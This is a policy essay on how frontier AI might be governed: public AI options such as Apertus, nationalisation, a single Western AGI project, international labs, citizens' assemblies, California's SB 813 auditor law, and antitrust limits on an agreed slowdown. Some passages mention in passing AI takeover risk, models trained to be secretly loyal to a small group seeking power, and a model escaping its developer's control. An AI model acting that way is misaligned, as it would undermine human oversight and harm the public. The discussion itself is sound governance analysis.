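Proponents of publicly provided AI argue that a government with its own AI can do a job itself if contractors charge too much, and that no single executive can cut off its access. They cite Elon Musk's control of Starlink, the satellite service on which Ukraine relied. Public researchers could also work on problems that offer little profit, such as food insecurity or veterans' benefits. Finally, they argue that companies underinvest in safety research, so the government should be able to build and test its own frontier models.

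Sitaraman and Pascal argue that a public option for AI requires hiring people as well as buying chips. An agency with good engineers can also tell whether a private company's product is worth the money. Those engineers could help a regulator judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, so a public option could help with safety even if few people used its models.

The argument about prices is weaker. A public option restrains private companies' prices only if their customers would switch to it. A model that costs half as much but can't do the job won't push OpenAI to lower its prices. Lockwood (2024), who works in AI infrastructure, complains in *A critique of the call for public AI* that papers calling for public AI often rest on ideas six months out of date, which is a long time in the industry. A government that took three years to approve and build a data centre would have outdated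 chips too.

Governments could also help others own the infrastructure. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a cooperative cloud for research that universities, nonprofits and government would own and run together. Any surplus would go back to the users, so the cooperative would have no reason to overcharge them.

### What governments have built so far

Apertus is the best test of a publicly built model. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. It comes in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 graphics chips (GPUs). They published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data,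 so anyone can inspect how the model was made.

Training Apertus took substantial computing power for a university project. At full scale, each chip processed 723 tokens a second, so 4,096 of them would need about 59 days to process the data once. Swisscom (2025), the telecoms company that helped to pay for the work, says the supercomputing centre contributed over 10 million GPU hours in total, which includes research into other models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> for the larger model. The waiting period in California's SB 27 would begin at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so it wouldn't apply to Apertus.

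Apertus has had mixed results. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that it was the strongest fully open model on multilingual tests. But *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the original 70-billion-parameter version remains well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses and likes Apertus, estimates that it was already about two years behind the best American models at launch. Part of the gap comes from the developers' choice to exclude data whose owners had opted out of AI training.

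Apertus has nonetheless found users, with more than four million downloads by September 2026 and at least 70 outside deployments known to its community lead. The canton of Ticino has chosen it to translate administrative documents, many of them sensitive, without sending them to a commercial provider. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested it for a service that answers citizens' questions and decided it wasn't ready for clients. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, added images and audio and improved its reasoning. In the announcement from the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026), Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models".

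American efforts have produced less that is fully public. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal pilot, gives researchers computing power and data, but Sitaraman and Pascal found in 2024 that it was small and depended on contributions from the dominant AI companies. The Department of Energy's FASST programme, for which the president's budget that year requested $455 million, also seemed likely to rely on private infrastructure. If public researchers need these companies' permission to use computing power, they don't have much of an alternative to them.

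California's CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, is at an earlier stage. *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reported on 1 December that the CalCompute consortium was preparing an assessment of the state's computing resources and workforce needs. Some public colleges are already setting up data centres and designing rivals to ChatGPT, while still working with commercial providers, according to *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026).

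The newest large effort is Current AI, which started at the Paris AI summit in 2025 and is raising $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to proprietary AI. Its first prototype, a chatbot built in seven weeks, runs on Apertus, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*.

These are small sums next to private spending. Anthropic's almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $109 million a day:

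| Public effort | Size | Time in which Anthropic spends as much |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus and related research | 10 million GPU hours, or $30 million at an assumed $3 an hour | 7 hours |
| FASST | $455 million requested for a year | 4 days |
| Current AI | $2.5 billion sought over five years | 23 days |

Apertus therefore provides little evidence about whether a government could build a frontier model, since no government has paid for one. It does suggest that a public model far behind the frontier can be useful, at least for translation and other work where privacy and openness matter more than ability. Governments might be able to reach the frontier more cheaply if the AI boom ends in a crash. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* summarises a March 2026 proposal for Congress to turn data centres stranded by a crash into a public cloud.

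### Public shares and nationalisation

Public ownership of the AI companies themselves became a topic of debate in American politics in 2026. Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) reported in June that US officials were considering a stake in the industry. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue in the left-wing magazine The Nation that critics of government stakes in big companies overlook their civic benefits. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocks Republicans for embracing such stakes after years of calling Democrats socialists.

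A minority stake gives the public a share of the profits, but not necessarily any say over safety. It may also make a slowdown less likely. If the government owns 10% of a company worth $1 trillion, and a six-month pause would cut the company's value by 5%, ordering the pause would cost the government $5 billion. Shares with special voting rights could give the government a veto over risky decisions, but it would still lose money whenever it used the veto.

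Full nationalisation would give the government control. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs shouldn't own one. Sitaraman and Pascal don't call for nationalisation, but they make a more detailed argument that also favours government control. If AI itself becomes dangerous, they would prefer public employees to encounter it first. Officials would probably study it in a closed, classified facility. They would have less commercial reason to release it early, and the government has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples.

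The secrecy that makes a facility secure also makes it hard to hold to account. Sitaraman and Pascal rely on Congress and the press to oversee public AI, but neither sees much of a classified programme. They acknowledge the government's record of abuses, including its surveillance of civil rights leaders, and ask for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. The secrecy around the administration's model-testing framework isn't encouraging.

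Public ownership also faces practical obstacles. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, which would be enormously expensive here, and the government can't compel the researchers to stay. Adam Thierer notes in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership, and he opposes both for AI. That history is a reason for suspicion but not a conclusive one, because governments did keep nuclear weapons out of private hands.

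### Would one Western project be safer?

If five labs each run an independent 4% risk of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96<sup>5</sup>, or about 18%. A single lab with the same 4% risk looks much safer and has no domestic rival to outrun, which makes merging the labs attractive. But this argument assumes that the merged project would take no more risk than one lab does now.

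Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. They agree that one project would reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside it could still race each other and regulation could also slow labs that stayed separate. Competition also has some safety benefits, since rivals scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

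The effect on the American lead over China is less clear. Suppose that separate American labs would reach AGI in 30 months and China in 36. If pooling the labs' chips in one project brought the American date forward to 24 months, the lead would grow from 6 months to 12, and the project could spend the extra time on safety. But if China responded by merging its own labs and also gained 6 months, the lead would be back to 6, and the dangerous period would start half a year earlier. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project. And a government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause at the crucial moment.

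Information security has a similar trade-off. A single project has fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it is also a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson think merging projects would probably stop some weaker thieves from stealing a model. They are less sure it would stop China, which would have the resources and a stronger motive to try.

Their main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. The project would have no competitors with the expertise to expose its wrongdoing, and no commercial pressure to let others use its best models. It would also be close to one government and one president. A small group might train the models to be secretly loyal to itself and use them to seize power permanently. Good design could help, for instance by limiting the project to basic training and safety tests and letting many companies adapt and sell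 the models. But a project that is already very powerful might ignore such limits, while companies have to respond to competitors or lose business.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it's very unclear whether merging would be good, and guess that it would be bad on balance. The answer depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Suppose a merger cuts the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but adds 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the takeover risk at 10% should reject the merger, because it removes only 2 points of that risk, while someone who puts it at 50% should accept, because it removes 10. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%.

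Events since they wrote have strengthened both sides. They thought regulating the bad effects of racing between Western labs seemed "pretty feasible", but listed this as one way they might be wrong. Two years later, Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law, and Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause on its own. But the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed how freely an administration can act without published criteria, and a president would have far more discretion over a single public lab than over private ones.

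Some people accept that a merger is dangerous but think it will happen anyway, so the government should plan a good one early. Hadshar and Davidson disagree that it is inevitable. Rising training costs push towards fewer projects, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. The government can also get closely involved through contracts, as it does with weapons makers.

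### The comparison with CERN

An international laboratory would be harder for any one president to misuse, because several governments would share control of it. CERN is the usual model. Its member states share the cost of machines that none of them would want to build alone. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available.

Almost none of the CERN model transfers easily to frontier AI. A lab that trains models capable of cyberattacks can't publish everything it makes, and its member states would have military uses in mind from the beginning. CERN costs a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, which Anthropic spends on computing in roughly two weeks. Most importantly, CERN has no commercial competitors, so its physicists can take their time. A joint AI laboratory would be one more competitor unless its member states also restrained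 their own companies.

In a podcast about Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Hadshar discusses a different precedent, the "Intelsat model", which treats AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project. Intelsat, founded in 1964, ran a shared network of communications satellites. Countries held votes in proportion to their investment, and the United States began with a majority. This model fits AI better because it gives the country with the most advanced companies a reason to join and lets members sell what they build, but it gives smaller members much less protection against the largest one.

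The stakes are higher for AGI than for satellites. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government. The project's voting rules, written to settle who pays for chips, might then determine who governs everyone. Forethought drafted a treaty in plain English in *An international project to develop AGI*, but describes the work as unfinished and doesn't plan to continue it.

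### Which proposals could slow AI down?

Most of these proposals do something about market power, but they differ greatly in what they do about speed:

| Proposal | Market power | Speed of development |
|---|---|---|
| Utility-style duties | Reduce it directly | No limit; may increase competition |
| Public option | Reduces it if the product is good enough | No limit on private labs |
| Minority public stake | Little change, but the public shares the profits | No limit without special voting rights |
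| Nationalisation or one national project | Moves it to the state | Government can set the pace at home |
| International laboratory | Shares it among governments | Members can set the pace if they also restrain their own labs |

Utility duties could even work against a slowdown. Narechania and Sitaraman want cheaper access to chips, cloud computing and data so that more companies can build models, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually make the race more dangerous. Price caps are a partial exception because they would reduce the winner's profits. A public lab that tried to match OpenAI would also add a competitor, while a project like Apertus, which stays well behind the frontier, adds little to the race.

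A single national project would also remove the antitrust problem, because no rival American labs would be left to make an agreement. But a government doesn't have to own the labs to control how fast they advance. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that separate projects could continue under a rule that a central body must approve the training of any significantly more capable model. This rule would be a licensing law, and several companies would remain with the skill to notice if the government abused it.

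## The case for multistakeholder bodies and citizens' assemblies

Licensing laws and national laboratories both leave the final decision to a government, and many people who distrust the AI companies don't trust governments much more. A multistakeholder body shares the decision among companies, officials, civil society groups and outside experts. A citizens' assembly is made up of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear from experts, debate the question and make recommendations.

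Control of a multistakeholder body depends on four design choices: who holds the seats, who appoints the members, who funds the body, and what it can compel anyone to do. The label "multistakeholder" is flattering but reveals none of these. A body with ten nonprofits and two companies looks balanced, but if the companies fund it and can ignore its decisions, the nonprofits may have little influence.

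### The Partnership on AI

Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI in 2016 to work out good practice for AI. Its members are companies, nonprofits and academic groups, each of which sends its own people. Companies and charitable foundations fund the Partnership. It can't compel its members to do anything.

When the digital rights group Access Now joined the Partnership on AI, it wrote in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it looked forward to helping create and enforce ways of holding companies to account. It also warned that ethical principles were only a first step towards binding safeguards. It resigned in October 2020, after about a year. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that membership hadn't changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society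 systematically. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on technologies such as facial recognition, but the members disagreed too much for the Partnership to back one. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) notes that the group saw little prospect of this changing.

The complaint about influence is the most damaging. Nonprofits and civic groups made up more than half of the Partnership's members at the time, but they had no means of making a company listen. The dispute over facial recognition is less clearly the Partnership's fault, since a group that wants a ban will be unhappy in any consensus-based body that includes companies that don't want one. A body on pacing would have the same trouble if it included both Meta and campaigners for a permanent halt.

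The Partnership survived the resignation and reported 126 partner organisations in 2024. It has published guidance on deploying AI models and started a public database of AI incidents, which is now a separate nonprofit. In December 2025 an Apple executive chaired its board, which also had members from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Ford Foundation. The guidance and the database are useful, but a company that ignores the guidance loses little except goodwill.

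### How SB 813 lost its stakeholders

California tried to give such bodies some power. SB 813 was originally about how long occupational therapists keep their records, according to the earlier versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), but by March 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney had turned it into a bill about "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". The state's attorney general would designate these private bodies for three years at a time, and they would certify AI models and applications as safe. Certification would protect a company from almost any lawsuit over injury or property damage, unless its misconduct was intentional.

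The bill guaranteed stakeholders very little, despite the name "multistakeholder". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2025), found that the bill set no threshold for independence from the industry. Each organisation would audit its own independence, and the attorney general couldn't change its plan. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, thought only a handful of bodies, including itself, were qualified to do the certifying.

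The legal protection made this much worse, because a company that feared lawsuits would have had a strong reason to pick the most lenient certifier. The committee warned of a race to the bottom. In its example, a firm notices serious faults in certified driving software but sends its cars out anyway, and if one of them kills a pedestrian, the family can't sue.

McNerney first agreed to weaken the protection to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut. Later versions of *SB 813* replaced the regulatory organisations with "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, which are essentially specialist auditors. In a January 2026 version, a multistakeholder partnership was only one of several kinds of body that could become an IVO.

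By June the stakeholders had moved to a proposed seven-member state commission that would set voluntary standards for the auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists one seat each for a larger AI business, a smaller AI business, academia, civil society, workers, the state accountancy board and the attorney general. The governor would have appointed the first four. Encode objected to giving one branch of government so much influence, and McNerney agreed to let each house of the legislature make an appointment. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and all the other fields that use AI.

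The final law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, has no commission. Instead, the state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The bill originally had "multistakeholder" in its title, but the law doesn't guarantee seats to workers or consumers. The agency consults consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate".

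*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, confirms that the law is also voluntary. No company has to hire an IVO before releasing a model. The legal shield is gone too, and in a lawsuit an audit counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This is a big improvement on the 2025 bill, though it gives companies less reason to pay for an audit.

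A companion law, AB 1405, has more force. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the law sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that AB 1405 requires a public registry by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from covered work after that. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing.

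### Verification with a licence

Other governments are taking up IVOs in stronger and weaker forms. According to PolicyRisk, Virginia's 2026 law only requires a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. Illinois's law does not use the term, but it requires audits and gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need. Developers must publish summaries of the findings. Auditors that qualify in California may well find their first customers among frontier developers through the Illinois law.

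The strongest version is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, shortly before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal centre would license IVOs, set rules on their conflicts of interest, and suspend those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to retain an IVO, have it check their compliance twice a year, and show it unredacted records. The centre could refer its findings to the attorney general.

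| Body | Who holds seats | Who appoints | Who pays | What it can compel | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Companies, nonprofits, academics | Members send their own people | Companies and foundations | Nothing | Active |
| SB 813's regulatory organisations | No fixed seats | Attorney general designates the body | Companies seeking certificates | Loss of a certificate | Dropped |
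| SB 813's commission | Business, academia, civil society, labour, officials | Mostly the governor | The state | Nothing; standards are voluntary | Dropped |
| California's IVOs | Auditors | State agency designates them | The companies they assess | Nothing | Law signed; criteria due by 2028 |
| IVOs in the federal draft | Auditors | Federal centre licenses them | The companies they assess | Access to records | Not law |

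The bodies with the broadest membership have the least power, and the one with real power has no seats for stakeholders. This isn't too surprising, because a legislature will more readily give legal powers to a profession with qualifications and a duty of confidentiality than to a group of people who disagree. But auditors can only check a company against a standard, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

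### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants ordinary people to decide AI policy. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for selecting them by lot, and pointed to older traditions of direct participation such as New England town meetings and Brazilian participatory budgeting. The case for a lottery is that nobody can buy a seat or campaign for one, and members don't have to worry about re-election.

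Eleven days after Amodei's essay, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, applied the idea to the slowdown in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026). The essay calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the labs and national governments.

Landemore and Tang think the AI race is a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt is a game named after a parable of Rousseau's, in which a party of hunters can bring down a stag only if everyone stays at their post. A hunter who leaves to catch a hare gets a small but certain meal, and the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, so they leave only if they fear that someone else will.

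In this version of the two-lab game, a lone racer gets 2 points instead of 5. If a lab thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* points from pacing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it should pace if *p* is above one half. Pacing is harder to justify with more rivals. If one defector spoils the slowdown for everybody, a lab with four rivals has to be more than 50% sure that all four will pace. If their choices are independent, it needs to be about 84% sure of each one.

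Landemore and Tang conclude that the labs need assurance more than coercion, and that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Embedded evaluators can do some of this verification. But if the labs appoint the evaluators and also set the risk thresholds, rival labs have little reason to feel reassured, and rival governments have even less.

The argument depends heavily on the payoffs. If a lone racer gets 5 points, assurance that the others will pace only makes cheating more tempting, unless the witness can also trigger a penalty. Landemore and Tang argue that a temporary lead isn't worth much if it might ruin everyone, including the leader. That may well be right when the risk is high, but Fudenberg and Koh found that firms race when it is lower.

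Citizens also can't inspect a training run, so a sensible division of labour would have evaluators establish what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, while the assembly judges whether the remaining risk is worth taking. People may disagree about whether getting cancer drugs two years earlier is worth a 1% chance of a disaster, and AI researchers have no special authority on that question.

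### From a recommendation to a decision

An essay from the month before gives a fuller account of how a global process might run, although its subject is a constitution for AI in general and not just the pace. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three tiers:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. This could produce an interim draft within months.
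2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries hold local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible. These feed a concluding global assembly, with the United Nations as the natural convenor, which can ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

The result would bind governments only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but campaigners could cite it, and flouting it would damage a government's reputation. Landemore adds that countries or companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and preferential chip supplies.

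Those penalties would work best on the countries that matter least to frontier AI development. The United States has most of the leading labs and a large say over who gets advanced chips, so it's hard to see who would cut it off. Landemore concedes that many signatories violate the Universal Declaration every day, and expects such a norm to gain influence over decades. That would be too slow to limit models due next year.

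An assembly's recommendation could gain force sooner if someone who already has power commits to it in advance. Congress could promise to vote on the proposal within 60 days. A regulator could be required to adopt the proposed risk threshold or publish its reasons for refusing. The labs could also write the threshold into a pausing contract of the kind Alaga and Schuett describe, so that crossing it triggers a pause. Without such a commitment, an assembly may change very little. Essays in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* on online participation under the Obama administration and in Singapore warn that it can attract plenty of engagement without giving people real influence.

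### What the companies' own exercises found

AI companies have already asked the public about AI several times. Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its programme, describes the main exercises:

| Exercise | Who took part | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022, on bullying in virtual reality | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | More forums, but no standing body |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | A test model trained on their principles |
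| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | 10 teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Prototypes; nothing near OpenAI's reach |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024, on generative AI | More than 1,000 people each time | No standing body |
| Anthropic's AI interviewer, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | No public role in the 2026 constitution |

The 2023 Anthropic experiment is the most encouraging because researchers trained a model on the public's principles and could measure the result. That model was less biased than the standard one in some areas. Anthropic also added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But in January 2026 it published a new constitution written by a small internal team, with input from Claude and a few outside experts. None of these exercises decided whether a company would release a model or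 how fast it would develop the next one.

They also differ in how far they count as deliberation. Meta's participants discussed the questions in small groups, while Anthropic's 81,000 users were interviewed individually by an AI. The size of Anthropic's sample can mislead. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and one of 81,000 about a third of a point, but Claude users aren't a random sample of the wider population. Suppose they make up 15% of a population, and 80% of them want faster AI development, compared with 40% of everyone else. The true figure for the population is 46%, but interviews with Claude users would give 80%, however many took part.

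Landemore's first tier has the same problem on a bigger scale, and the models' own values might also skew their summaries of what the world wants. An investigation by The Economist compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey and found that their apparent values were in some cases more secular or more individualist than those of any society in the survey. Landemore suggests having several models debate to create a record of their disagreements, but the same few companies would still control the models. Publishing the answers with the names removed would be a better check, since universities could then redo the summaries.

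### What a neutral convenor could add

A citizens' assembly or multistakeholder body might also be useful simply as a host for the regular meetings between rival labs that the White House accord promises. A neutral host could improve on private talks in three mundane ways.

The convenor could collect sensitive data from each lab separately. Suppose the labs have agreed to use at most 40% of their chips for frontier research. If they tell each other their figures, each learns how much effort its rivals are putting in, which can make a race more dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Publishing an average doesn't always hide the individual figures. With two labs and an average of 35%, a lab that uses 30% can work out that its rival uses 40%. The convenor should publish only whether each lab is within the limit.

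It could also publish minutes, with the agenda, the people present and what they decided. Some details would have to stay secret, such as an unpatched software flaw. SB 813 has a good rule for this. An IVO may redact trade secrets and security information from the annual report the bill requires, but it has to describe and justify what it removed, and keep the full text for five years. Under a similar rule for meetings, a court or regulator could check later whether redactions made for "security" hid talk about prices.

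Finally, such a body could give seats to people the labs wouldn't think to invite. Before the first international AI summit in 2023, trade unions and rights groups wrote to the British prime minister that the event had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI (summarised in the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*). A union might ask what happens to translators during the extra year gained by a slowdown, and a patients' group might ask which medical models have to wait. Access Now's experience suggests that they would need more than a seat. For instance, the convenor could require the companies to answer their questions in writing, and could then publish the answers.

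California's working groups will test part of this, since a state agency will bring together engineers from rival companies and report the findings to the legislature. But the groups will discuss how to choose and judge auditors, not how fast anyone should develop AI.

### Money, legitimacy and time

Most of these bodies need the industry's money. California lets companies pay their IVOs as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but a company that dislikes a report can still hire a different IVO the next year. An evaluator with five clients that each pay $4 million risks losing a fifth of its income whenever it gives one of them a harsh report. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested government funding, or a pool that doesn't tie an evaluator to any one developer. If an outsider allocated the pool, no single lab could withhold its $4 million from a particular evaluator. All five could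 still shrink the pool together if they found the evaluators too strict, so a compulsory levy would be safer.

Executives have little legitimacy when they set the pace of AI development themselves. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a handful of executives and officials are making these decisions in backroom meetings without political accountability, and cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collects five national polls, each worded differently, in which between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. These polls don't settle how long a slowdown should last or what people would give up for it, and a citizens' assembly has the time to work through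 such questions.

The US government could easily dismiss an assembly chosen by lottery from the whole world. Out of 100 members, about 18 would be Indian, 17 Chinese and 4 American, and a US senator would be unlikely to accept a limit on American companies from that body. The Chinese members could attend only if the Chinese government let them, and they might not feel free to speak, which would undermine the assembly's independence from governments.

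Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a national council of 100 people from across the United States. They would serve for two years after a three-month briefing and choose among constitutions for AI that others had drafted. Experts from government and industry would compile the briefing materials, which would give the industry a say before the council met. Americans might accept such a council's verdict, but it would do nothing to reassure the Chinese government, so the domestic and international races probably need different bodies.

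Some scholars doubt that temporary assemblies deserve so much attention. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on random selection and deliberation, and should focus on enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. The concern is partly justified here, because the labs can keep lobbying after an assembly disbands. Its recommendations therefore need unions, parties or campaigners who will still be pressing for them a year later.

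Time is another obstacle. Landemore accepts that a full deliberative process would take years, which is why the chatbots come first. Some of the necessary organisation may already exist. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent global assembly that organisers were setting up to work on climate first. SB 813 took about 18 months to go from a proposal for regulatory organisations to a signed law, and companies may wait until 2028 for the first designated IVO.

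However, an assembly doesn't have to meet during the emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests convening one beforehand to set the limits within which officials may act, and asking it afterwards to review whether they acted legitimately. For example, the assembly might decide in January that an agency may suspend for up to 30 days any model that escapes its developer's control, as long as the agency publishes its reasons. If a model escaped in June, the agency could act the same afternoon, and the assembly would review the decision in the autumn. A government would first have to give the agency that power.

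## Does antitrust law already forbid a coordinated slowdown?

Until governments act, the labs could still try to agree among themselves to slow down. In the United States such an agreement would probably be illegal, or at least risky enough that a careful lawyer would advise against it. Sharing warnings about hackers or running joint safety tests carries much less legal risk. No court has yet ruled on an agreement to slow down AI, so the answer has to come from older cases about telephones, engineers, cinemas and cars.

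### What a plaintiff has to prove

A customer who sues under Section 1 of the Sherman Act has to show that rivals made an agreement, that it restrained trade unreasonably, and that it harmed the customer.

A company that slows down alone doesn't violate Section 1, and neither do several companies that slow down at the same time for reasons of their own. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), phone and internet customers claimed that the big regional phone companies had a pact, since they had all stayed out of each other's territories. The customers quoted the head of one company, who had said that competing in a neighbour's territory might make a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right". The Supreme Court threw the case out because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory, and plaintiffs have to present facts that make an agreement plausible before they can demand internal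 documents.

But rivals can make an agreement without signing or discussing anything. In 1934 the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all eight names on it, asking them to set a minimum ticket price for cinemas that showed their films later. The distributors mostly went along. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) the Supreme Court found a conspiracy, without proof that the distributors had discussed it with each other. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same invitation and acted as if they would accept.

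Almost every contract restrains trade a little, since a baker who promises all of today's bread to one café can't sell it to another. Courts therefore condemn only unreasonable restraints, using one of two tests to identify them. Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement because of its type, without asking whether it did any good. Price fixing is the standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that courts usually treat agreements to limit output the same way, quoting the Supreme Court in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football.

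Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show substantial harm to competition. The defendants can then argue that the agreement also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have helped just as much.

An agreed pause sounds a lot like a limit on output, because the labs would be promising not to develop or release products. The labs would answer that courts apply the per se rule only to kinds of agreement they know well, and that nobody has litigated an AI pause before. They could also cite *Board of Regents* itself. The Court applied the rule of reason there after all, because college teams can't play each other without agreeing on some rules. (The NCAA still lost.)

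That argument works best when a delay supports a real joint project. If two labs spend four weeks testing each other's new models and promise not to release either until the tests are finished, the delay is part of the testing. If they only promise to release nothing for a year, the promise supports no project, and a court could well condemn it without examining its effects.

The plaintiff's own injury matters too. Under the Clayton Act, which supplements the Sherman Act, customers can recover three times what they lost. Suppose a jury decides that an illegal slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less. Ten million subscribers would lose $240 million in a year, and the companies would owe them $720 million. A customer who wants only a court order needs to show only a threatened loss.

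### Why safety may not be a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to compete on price. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public, which was a plausible concern because engineers design structures such as bridges.

The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. It called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead). Congress had already decided that competition is good for the country, so defendants can't win by proving that it is dangerous in their own industry. The justices also worried that other industries would seek the same exception, since cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people if badly made, and their manufacturers could make the same argument.

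This is a problem for the labs, which want to slow down because they think their competition is dangerous. In the earlier example of a slowdown that benefits the public, a court following *Professional Engineers* would count the $3 billion of delayed benefits against the companies and ignore the $6 billion of harm averted. In 2021 a unanimous Supreme Court repeated in *NCAA v. Alston* that defendants who want an exception for important social goals should ask Congress.

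Lower courts have sometimes been more flexible. The American Medical Association used to tell doctors not to work with chiropractors, and in 1983 a federal appeals court let it argue that it was protecting patients, though it still lost the case. To succeed, the association had to prove that its concern for patients was genuine and reasonable, that this concern was its main motive, and that it couldn't have protected patients with less damage to competition. A lab that tried the same defence would probably struggle most with the last requirement, because plaintiffs could point to embedded evaluators, public warnings and lobbying for a law as less harmful alternatives.

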